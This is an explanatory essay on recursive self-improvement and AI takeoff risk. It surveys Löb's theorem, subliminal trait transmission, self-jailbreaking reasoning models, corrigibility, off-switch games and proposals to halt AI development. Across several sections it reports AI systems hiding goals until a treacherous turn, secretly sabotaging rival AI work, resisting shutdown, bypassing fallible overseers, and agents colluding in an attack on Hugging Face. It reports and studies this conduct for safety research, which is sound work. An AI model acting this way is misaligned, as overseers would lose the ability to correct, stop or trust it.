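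A machine can easily check some rewrites, for example by proving that a faster sorting routine gives the same answers as the old one. Changes to the part that reasons are harder to check. A machine builds a cleverer successor to find plans and proofs that it couldn't find itself, so it can't check them all in advance. It needs a general reason to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that this is a much stronger requirement than approving a single action.

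Suppose that the original and its successor both reason in the same theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □X for the statement "T proves X". To trust its successor fully, the original must be able to prove, for every statement X on which the successor might act:

□X → X

The formula □X → X means that if T proves X, then X is true. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes that its theorems are true, but in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a theory like T can prove □X → X only if it can already prove X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states this result for any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

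The proof uses three properties of provability:

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X.
- T proves that □(X → Y) implies □X → □Y.
- T proves that □X implies □□X.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then X." Arithmetic can express such sentences. The argument then takes six steps.

1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → X).
2. By the first two properties, T proves □L → (□□L → □X).
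3. By the third property, □L implies □□L, so T proves □L → □X.
4. If T also proves □X → X, then T proves □L → X.
5. But □L → X is exactly what L means, so T proves L.
6. By the first property, T now proves □L, and step 4 gives X.

The proof uses the assumption of trust only at step 4. If the original trusts its successor about every statement, X can be any statement, including 0 = 1. T then proves that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it proves everything else. An agent that reasoned in such a theory could prove that any rewrite was an improvement, and also that it wasn't. So a consistent agent can't prove that its own present reasoning is fully trustworthy, or that the same reasoning in a successor is.

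The theorem rules out one kind of certainty, but none of this shows that goals will drift. An agent can build a successor without proof, as people do when they train a new model, and the successor may turn out well.

### Partial escapes from the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves a successor much like itself, with the same goals, and that successor approves another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

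The simplest workaround uses a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor limited to T₉₉ is trustworthy. This rules out unlimited self-improvement, because the sequence reaches T₀ after a hundred rewrites and stops. Each successor also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, even though it is supposed to be more intelligent.

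Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also presented two constructions for endless chains of agents. In both, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's reasoning falls below a strength set at the start. One of them, due to Benja Fallenstein, uses the symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number. The parent has to show only that whatever its successor proves about κ is true of κ − 1. This is enough for a goal such as avoiding disaster for the next κ steps, because κ safe steps include κ − 1 safe steps, but not for goals that can hold for κ and fail for κ − 1.

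Agents can also trust their successors too much. An agent that has to press a button once might decide not to press it now because its successor will. If every successor reasons the same way, no agent ever presses it. This is called the procrastination paradox, and some ways of getting around Löb's theorem lead to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought they had only partly solved the problem, and they had no satisfactory solution for agents that reason with probabilities.

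*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests another compromise, which is to let the machine rewrite only certain parts of its source code. The machine then can't improve the other parts, which may be the ones that matter most.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, also run into the obstacle, and it offers two new logics that avoid it. The three properties above and a self-referring sentence are enough to derive Löb's theorem, so any logic that avoids the obstacle must give up or limit at least one of them. An agent without the third property, for instance, might believe something without believing that it believed it. Although this plausibly describes a person, it is an awkward foundation for an agent that has to understand itself before rewriting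 itself.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard objects to the whole proof-based approach. AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about its surroundings still has to assume how probable different surroundings are. Hibbard considers those assumptions arbitrary, so in his view the proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates. He makes an exception for pure mathematics, where proofs don't depend on observation.

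Hibbard's point has held up well, because the self-improving systems built since then don't prove anything about the result of their changes. Zhang and colleagues describe replacing proof with measurement in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on benchmark scores. A later system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, estimates how well a line of descendants is likely to do. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, which may keep the tests challenging but also allows the standard of success to drift. Löb's theorem doesn't stop such systems from changing themselves, but nothing in their design guarantees that their goals will survive.

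### What learned systems pass on

A language model can influence its successor through training data. Companies increasingly use one model to write or select the examples the next one learns from. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested whether such data could pass on a trait unrelated to its content. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a copy of the same model, without that instruction, on them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

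They also tried this with a misaligned teacher, made by training a model on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done. They again kept only numbers, and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so it seems to depend on how closely the two networks match rather than on a hidden message that any reader could in principle decode.

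Because of that limitation, starting afresh with a new network would largely prevent this kind of transmission. But a company that repeatedly fine-tunes one base model could pass on a trait that nobody could find by reading the data. Good traits could presumably spread the same way as bad ones. An AI that understood its own position wouldn't have to rely on accidental transmission, and Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could allow a single unaligned AI to corrupt all later ones deliberately.

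An agent's goals and habits can also change while it works. Some agents keep a record of past tasks and consult it during new ones, so their behaviour changes although their weights don't. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents before and after they gained experience. One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful programming requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up a memory from ordinary software tasks. Nobody had attacked it or given it malicious examples. A likely explanation is that a record full of completed tasks makes an agent more inclined to complete the next one.

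Training can have a similar effect. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and are usually made by training an existing model on worked solutions in mathematics, science or programming. They gave 313 harmful requests to a range of reasoning models and to the models these were made from, then used a language model to grade how harmful the answers were. The share of harmful answers rose from less than 5% in the original models to between 60% and 95% in the reasoning versions.

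In 20% to 60% of these failures, depending on the model, the model had reasoned its way into helping. For example, one model asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find such passages and checked its accuracy against 250 examples they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 found about 93% of the real cases, and about 94% of the cases it reported were real.

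The training made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, though they could still recognise them as harmful. They identified the problem in their written reasoning in more than 85% of these cases, and they classified 95% to 99% of the requests correctly when Yong and Bach asked them to. One of the models was trained on only 1,000 examples, which contained none of the usual excuses, such as "hypothetical" or "maybe the user".

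The repair took only 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety. After Yong and Bach added them to the training data, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. It still produced excuses in about 37% of the cases where it went on to behave safely. The experiments covered fairly small models with openly available weights, mostly in English, and Yong and Bach can't explain every failure.

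Together, these experiments give some support to both halves of premise 4. Without anyone intending it, traits can persist across generations and ordinary improvement can weaken safety. But refusing a harmful request is a habit, not a final goal, and nobody has followed a system's final goals through a long series of redesigns. The researchers were also looking for damage, so it is unsurprising that most of the drift they found was bad. The Yong and Bach repair suggests that people can correct some drift easily if they test for it after every round. In a loop without people, the correction would depend on a system that might itself have drifted.

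### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent capable systems from improving themselves. If their designers gave them a revulsion against changing their own code, he argued, they might build other agents to make the changes. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues the opposite from much the same premises. If people should fear a more capable AI whose goals they can't control, he reasons, an AI about to build one should fear it too.

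Salib considers whether an AI could align its successor more easily than people can align AI. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that could give its successor a copy of its own reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training. But if that formula rewards a system only for paperclips it makes itself, the successor would compete with the original AI for metal.

The two systems could instead share a reward function, but that wouldn't help if the first AI had learned to care about something else. Training rewarded it for bending metal into paperclips, so it might have come to value the bending. The successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that, and the first AI would regard a world full of cast paperclips as a failure. Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys in levels where keys were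 scarce. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

The AI also couldn't easily copy what it had actually learned to value, because those goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret. Exact copies would have the same goals, but if each cared only about the metal it bent itself, they would compete. An AI whose goals drifted couldn't count on returning to its old ones because, as Salib argues in a shorter version of the paper, it would want to keep its new goals.

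Salib is less convincing about modest improvements. He accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively safe upgrade, though he thinks people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and a much faster mind might develop new priorities. But an AI could also rent more processors, make its code more efficient or improve its scaffold, all without retraining its weights, so it might improve a great deal before it had to risk its goals.

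He then argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align the result with its own goals.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people, taken by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause | High |
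| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He argues that the orders in which alignment comes early, which look dangerous, would be likely only if alignment were easy, in which case people would soon solve it too.

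That last step isn't safe. An AI with a simple goal, such as maximising a number, could find alignment much easier than its makers do, because it only has to pass on that goal, while they have to specify everything they care about. Salib would presumably reply that training doesn't produce such simple and accessible goals. That is true of present models but might not be true of a system that had redesigned itself to be easier to understand.

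Based on this ranking, Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence the decision. Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, when GPT-4 was new and not very good at AI research. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic sped up, but this hardly tests the prediction, because people there still set the research priorities, so the models have had no chance to decline the work.

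Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tells the story of Sable, an AI that holds back from making itself much smarter because it doesn't yet know how to preserve its goals. Snider (2025), in the LessWrong thread *Won't AIs have trouble making themselves smarter*, uses the story to illustrate his expectation that an AI could take over the world before it could build a more powerful AI that fully shared its values. Such a halt would protect the AI's goals, whatever they were, but not people. An online supplement to the book, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, argues that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, though not in ways that people would like. This is compatible with the story if the AI stops only until it has solved its own alignment problem.

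### What a voluntary halt would require

An AI would have to foresee the danger of building a misaligned successor and act on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain this danger. But a system that can explain a risk doesn't necessarily avoid it. Yong and Bach's models, for example, recognised harmful requests and helped anyway. Some systems may also contribute to self-improvement without knowing it. AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training by finding a change that scored well, and didn't have to consider what the next Gemini would value. Salib excludes such tools from his argument because they have no model of their own goals, but he calls using them to improve AI a serious danger.

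The AI would also need goals that lasted long enough to be worth protecting. A system that cares only about finishing its present task has little reason to object if that task is to build its replacement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been like this. Developers could also train a model to follow instructions or, in effect, to enjoy research, and either tendency might outweigh any concern about its successor.

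Even a far-sighted AI with stable goals might build a successor before solving alignment if it expected to be overtaken. Suppose it thinks a successor built now would have a 50% chance of sharing its goals. Waiting until it had solved alignment would raise the chance to 100%, but somebody else might build a more powerful system first, with only a 5% chance of sharing them. If the probability of being overtaken is *h*, waiting gives a chance of 1 − 0.95*h*, which is better than 50% only while *h* is below about 53%. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model that expected to be retired soon would have little to lose by building a successor that at least resembled it.

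Salib recognises the problem of rivals and suggests that AIs might cooperate better than people do. They could show one another their code, or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. At first there might also be only a few systems capable of self-improvement. He also considers that AIs might secretly prevent people from building better AI by corrupting data, planting bugs or damaging hardware. This would slow the cycle of self-improvement, but it would also mean that people had little control over the AIs they had built.

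Cooperation among AIs would also have to include every system that could build a stronger one. A model that didn't care what its successor valued could break the agreement, and a company in a hurry would have good reason to choose that model to build the successor.

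## Whether an unfriendly system could be stopped or corrected in time

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. Premise 5 holds that this wouldn't work for an unfriendly AI at takeoff, because nobody could correct it afterwards. People correct AI systems now, as Yong and Bach did with their reasoning model, but the premise concerns the first system that could prevent such a correction, and whether people would recognise it in time.

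### Why there may be only one try

Ord fears that recursive self-improvement would outpace safety research and society's response. He also fears that it would make each new model a bigger jump from the last, widen the leader's lead over its rivals, and let a single unaligned AI corrupt all later ones.

Bigger jumps in capability between releases matter because people learn about dangerous systems mainly from slightly weaker ones. Suppose a company releases a model every four months. If progress becomes three times as fast, each release brings a year's progress at the old pace, and nobody gets to study the systems that would have come in between.

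Faster progress also widens the gap between rivals. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a company three months behind the leader is missing thirty months of progress at the old pace. Anyone trying to contain the leader's AI with that company's would be using a system that was, in effect, two and a half years out of date.

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned that progress might become fastest once AI can do all of a laboratory's research. At about the same point, AI systems may acquire extremely dangerous abilities, and people may no longer understand the systems' work well enough to supervise it. Davidson also noted that software progress is hard to see from outside. A company can estimate how many chips a rival is buying, but not how quickly the rival's algorithms are improving.

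An unfriendly system could also gain by hiding its goal. If its makers would retrain it once they knew the goal, it serves that goal best by behaving well until they can no longer intervene. Bostrom called the moment when such a system turns on its makers the "treacherous turn".

People might remain formally in charge and still be unable to correct anything. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a loop in which AI does all the work and people approve each step. They may eventually stop understanding the proposals but approve them anyway because the AI argues that the proposals are safe. He compares this to a judge who must decide on bail after software labels the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to simple software in familiar cases, people would find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI's judgment about an even more capable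 one.

Leaving the supervision to AI as well wouldn't give people a second chance to get alignment right. Suppose they start a loop in which one AI builds each new system, another aligns it, and nobody intervenes again. As Conitzer points out, the initial combination of the two AIs either is aligned with humanity or isn't.

The kind of AI people would have to correct also depends on how far the self-improvement loop goes. If it produced only a much stronger version of today's AI, better computer security would help a good deal. An AI that ran factories and robots would be harder to contain. Conitzer also imagines an AI whose thinking people couldn't follow at all, which would leave them unable to supervise it meaningfully.

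The claim that there is only one try needs some qualification, because every weaker model is also a try. The lessons may carry over to stronger systems, in which case people would have had a lot of practice by the time it mattered. Conitzer is doubtful. He says leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone had clearly anticipated them. But people did find these failures in time to study them.

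### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

If many AI systems were about equally capable, people could use some of them to restrain one that misbehaved. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single system could instead become far more capable than all the others. The exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an extremely rapid takeoff.

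Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that builds tools for improving its own tools and keeps the best ones secret until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, partly to make itself better at developing such tools. Engelbart foresaw much about modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community. He expected AI to improve in the same way, across many firms that copied and traded with one another.

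Yudkowsky thought that AI systems would have trouble trading what they had learned. Two AIs of different designs might each learn what an apple is but store the idea in forms as different as two languages. He also thought that Engelbart's tools had done too little to improve the process that produced them, and that an AI that improved its own design would have a much tighter feedback loop.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Hanson said the lead tends to be large if past success makes further success easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small if information leaks, if firms share standards, or if they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these conditions and added the speed at which a competitor's output improves the competitor itself.

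The AI industry of 2026 meets some conditions on both sides. Several large companies are competing, and Conitzer names four start-ups that are also working on recursive self-improvement: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Researchers move between companies and take their knowledge with them. Language models also get most of their knowledge from human writing, which fits Hanson's view that an AI would have to inherit much of what people had already worked out.

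Yudkowsky's condition has become more important, though. AI now speeds up Anthropic's own research, and the company kept details out of METR's report partly to avoid helping others go faster. The acceleration METR found was smaller when it included other developers' models. That might mean Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers, or only that it is catching up after a slow period.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed. Hanson estimated that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, and he found it incredible that this could happen in a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected bringing an AI to the critical point to take some years, and that the argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have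 another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before.

A system that seemed to be making little progress might speed up suddenly. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that ran on a thousand processors and needed another fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then took over poorly defended computers across the internet, or found a legal way to rent more. He suggested that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI improve itself only ten times as fast. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would benefit from the additional machines.

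One reader objected that if takeoff began only when an AI could rewrite a textbook on AI, people might have years or decades of warning. Another replied that the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take control.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, addresses the related objection that a superintelligence might be able to deceive its owners, but they should notice and control it while it is still growing, before it becomes superintelligent. The post replies that developers don't know what their models can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards.

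The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. OpenAI didn't stop its agents before they broke into another company, and only later worked out that the agents were probably responsible. But the attack didn't require superintelligence, and OpenAI was still able to pause part of its training once it knew.

### Slow takeoff, separate services and slow adoption

Writers define "slow" and "fast" takeoff differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* entry calls a takeoff hard if it lasts months or less. A six-month takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and hard by LessWrong's.

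The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast by ordinary standards.

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, traces the disagreement mainly to what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI. He expects that by then weaker systems will have transformed the world, people will have had experience with serious failures, and the strongest system will face others nearly as strong. The events of 2026 fit his expectations fairly well. An AI-run attack on a real company occurred while people could still contain it, and METR measured an acceleration in AI research before the self-improvement loop had closed. But world output hasn't grown at anything like the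 rate needed to double in four years.

Economic growth might not give warning until very late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before it became transformative. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays the same. Total output then rises by 0.9% in the first year, 9% in the second and 82% in the third. A system could also become impossible to stop without having made anyone much richer, in which case economic growth would give no warning.

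K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single system to stop. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which AI consists of many separate services, each performing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. AI research is itself a collection of such tasks, so services could automate it and accelerate progress without any one agent rebuilding itself. People could replace a service that went wrong, and it would have no long-term goal that gave it a reason to resist.

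AlphaEvolve, which works on one program at a time, fits Drexler's description closely. The attack on Hugging Face shows how the arrangement can fail. OpenAI's agents had a limited task and were supposed to work separately, but hundreds of them acted together. Drexler expected differences between systems to make such collusion harder. These agents all came from one company, so they were a poor test of that safeguard, but a laboratory that runs thousands of copies of its best model also lacks it.

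The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to respond because new technology spreads slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, for example, because they first had to reorganise production. They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little harm if people restrict its access and monitor it, and engineers already know a good deal about how to do both.

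Even Anthropic, which has reason to emphasise what AI can do, partly agrees about the pace of change. Conitzer quotes the company's *When AI builds itself*, which says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. It adds that, for most people, such bottlenecks would still determine how fast life seemed to change.

Slow adoption gives less protection against a danger that arises inside a laboratory. AI companies adopt their own models very quickly, as OpenAI's growing use of AI for internal coding shows. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so the damage did not depend on customers adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary access control, which people know how to improve, but it is much less certain that people can improve it faster than the models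 learn to get around it.

### Why a running system might resist a halt

Instrumental convergence would give an AI with almost any goal a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, explores a possible exception. In its model, a robot can take an action immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it isn't sure what that is.

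Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

The robot does best by letting the person decide, because the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one. It accepts the off switch because the person knows something it doesn't. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would get 10 by acting and at most 10 by waiting. If it were certain of −20, it would switch itself off without asking. A system that is certain about its goal and how to achieve it gains nothing by deferring.

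The result also depends on how reliable the person is. Suppose the robot is 95% sure the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 on average, and waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 9.5. If the person decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only 8.45, so the robot bypasses the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. The paper describes the original assumptions about both as unrealistic in most cases.

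People may also know less than the machine, a case that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) addresses. In the example with odds of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the robot has discovered that the action is good but can't convince the person, who still sees only those odds. The person would switch it off because the average is −2, even though the person would be better off if the robot acted anyway. But a robot that was wrong about what the person wanted would behave the same way, and the person couldn't tell the two apart.

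As a self-improving system learns more about people, it has less left to learn from their decisions, so its reason to defer to them weakens. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The off-switch game also assumes that the system is trying to do what people want. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have no use for a person's opinion about whether it should continue. In laboratory experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though how often depends heavily on their instructions.

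In *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether designers could make a system accept correction even if its goals were wrong. Such a system would have to let its programmers change it or shut it down, without deceiving or manipulating them. It should also repair its safety mechanisms if they broke, or at least tell someone. It would have to keep these properties whenever it changed itself, and build them into any new system it made.

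One approach is to make the system indifferent to its off button. Suppose it expects a score of 100 if it carries on and 5 if someone presses the button. If the designers add a bonus of 95 for a press, both outcomes are worth the same and the system has no reason to prevent a shutdown. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it wouldn't make even a small sacrifice to repair a broken one, and it might build a successor without one. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

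This analysis leaves out that current developers can usually stop a model without its cooperation, because they control the computers it runs on. Stopping a model becomes difficult when it can copy itself to computers they don't control, or when it can influence the people who would decide whether to stop it.

### When a halt would have to come

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger divide the path to an AI takeover into stages. A seed AI begins to improve itself, probably with human help. It is "jailed" after the treacherous turn, when it has turned against its makers but they still control it. It becomes "hidden" if it escapes onto the internet before it is strong enough to take over. They expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the point at which an AI or group of AIs gains global power.

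Developers would have fewer ways to stop the system as it advanced. They could stop a seed AI by ending its training run. They could also switch off a confined AI, but it would have reason to hide the danger from them. If it had escaped and copied itself elsewhere, shutting down their data centre would leave those copies running. A halt is therefore easiest before the system has done anything alarming, and it may be impossible once the danger is obvious.

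To stop or correct an unfriendly system, people would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the system could prevent them. OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face just to identify its own agents as the probable culprits. A company or government could prepare some decisions in advance. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, by default, there won't be time for long deliberation and slow trial and error. Some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

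Davidson proposed warning signs that don't require any harm to have occurred. Companies without certain protections in place would pause when AI had doubled the pace of software progress or could carry out a wide range of difficult research tasks on its own. He defined the doubling as three years' worth of progress, at the 2020 to 2023 rate, in less than eighteen months.

METR's estimate for Anthropic comes close to that doubling, but METR measured benchmark scores rather than software progress alone, and compared them with a different period. So even a warning sign described three years earlier arrived as an uncertain estimate. Developers who waited for an unmistakable sign might be too late to halt the system, but acting on an early one would sometimes mean halting a harmless system.

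## The case for halting first and the price of waiting

The case for halting first starts from premise 6, that AI capability is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of how to make AI friendly. Suppose that, at present rates, developers are five years from an AI that can take over its own improvement, and researchers are fifteen years from knowing how to make such a system friendly. The dangerous system would arrive ten years too early. Halving the speed of capability research would still leave a five-year gap. A ten-year halt would close it, if safety research continued at its current pace. Until safety research catches up, time is more valuable than further progress in capability, which only brings the danger nearer.

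Premise 5 is the reason to halt first. Developers can start again if they stop too early, but they may be unable to stop if they wait too long. An unnecessary halt loses the good the systems would have done in the meantime, while an unfriendly takeoff could kill everyone. This favours a halt only if people would start again once it was safe, and if the wait does much less harm than the catastrophe it prevents. For at least a decade, Yudkowsky himself argued against a general halt.

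### From a safety feature to a worldwide ban

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) discussed only a brief halt by a single project, under the heading "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass". Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching on EURISKO, because nothing in the program would have made it friendly if it had taken off. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the possibility. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had been more careful. They reportedly put the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere at only three in a million, but they investigated it anyway and eventually showed that it couldn't happen.

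His remedy, the "controlled ascent" feature, relied on a counter inside the program. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. Whenever the programmers review it and find nothing wrong, they approve its changes and the counter resets. If 50,000 unapproved improvements accumulate, the program stops trying to improve itself and alerts the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down. It checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour.

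Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff consisting of a few very large improvements. A more advanced AI might also notice that something kept switching off its self-improvement and treat this as a bug, so he wanted such an AI to understand and accept the reason for the pause.

A program could become powerful enough to take off before its programmers had finished their work on friendliness, and the pause would give them time to catch up. But a project with a small lead would have to hurry, or a less careful rival would overtake it. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could justify a permanent delay, or an endless series of temporary ones.

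He rejected halting the whole field. He argued that humanity wasn't united enough to give up a technology like this, and that faster computers would keep making AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. A ban would therefore leave the work to countries and groups that ignored it, and eventually to a lone programmer. He also warned that people find complete safety too attractive. A policy with a 5% chance of removing a danger completely, and a 90% risk otherwise, leaves an overall risk of 85.5%, which is much worse than accepting a 20% risk.

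The Singularity Institute still took this view nine years later. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce, so the Institute promoted research on friendly AI instead. By contrast, the historian Michael Bess (2020) argued in *Plan B for Strong AI* that people should put off building strong AI until they could guarantee its safety, but he saw little in history to suggest that they would wait.

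By 2023 Yudkowsky had reversed his position. When an open letter that year asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, he replied in an essay for *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of the day, and he thought making a superhuman system safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half as long.

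He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised AI chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted governments to be willing to destroy it from the air. The only exception he might have allowed was for systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology.

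The falling limit partly addresses his own objection from 2001, when he assumed that computing power would keep spreading whatever governments decided. In 2023 he proposed that governments control it, but he gave no sign of thinking that they were likely to agree. His view of the alternative changed more. In 2001 he expected friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, and in 2023 he thought that researchers were nowhere near ready and wouldn't be much readier soon. An attempt to halt that is unlikely to succeed and leaves an 85.5% risk is a worse choice than proceeding at a 20% risk, but a better one than proceeding at a 99% risk.

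### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel rejected Yudkowsky's "Scary Idea" in 2010, but he did worry about dangerous technology in general. To buy time, Goertzel (2011) proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that people build an AI about as far above them in intelligence as they are above apes. This AI Nanny would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and help end disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

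Goertzel wanted a machine to do this because he thought people couldn't. He argued that nobody could halt the advance of technology, that small groups could do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people were becoming less able to monitor them. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that stayed friendly. He opposed permanent limits on technology, so his Nanny was temporary. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

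The main objection is that the Nanny would itself have to be friendly. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a friendly AI. If so, nobody could use a Nanny to gain time for solving them.

Goertzel had a partial answer. A Nanny that hardly changes itself doesn't need goals that survive endless redesign, which removes one of the hardest parts of the problem. But its designers would still have to get the goals right at the start. One goal would be for the Nanny to stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood the others. Goertzel conceded that it might misunderstand this goal too, and that he had no perfect solution.

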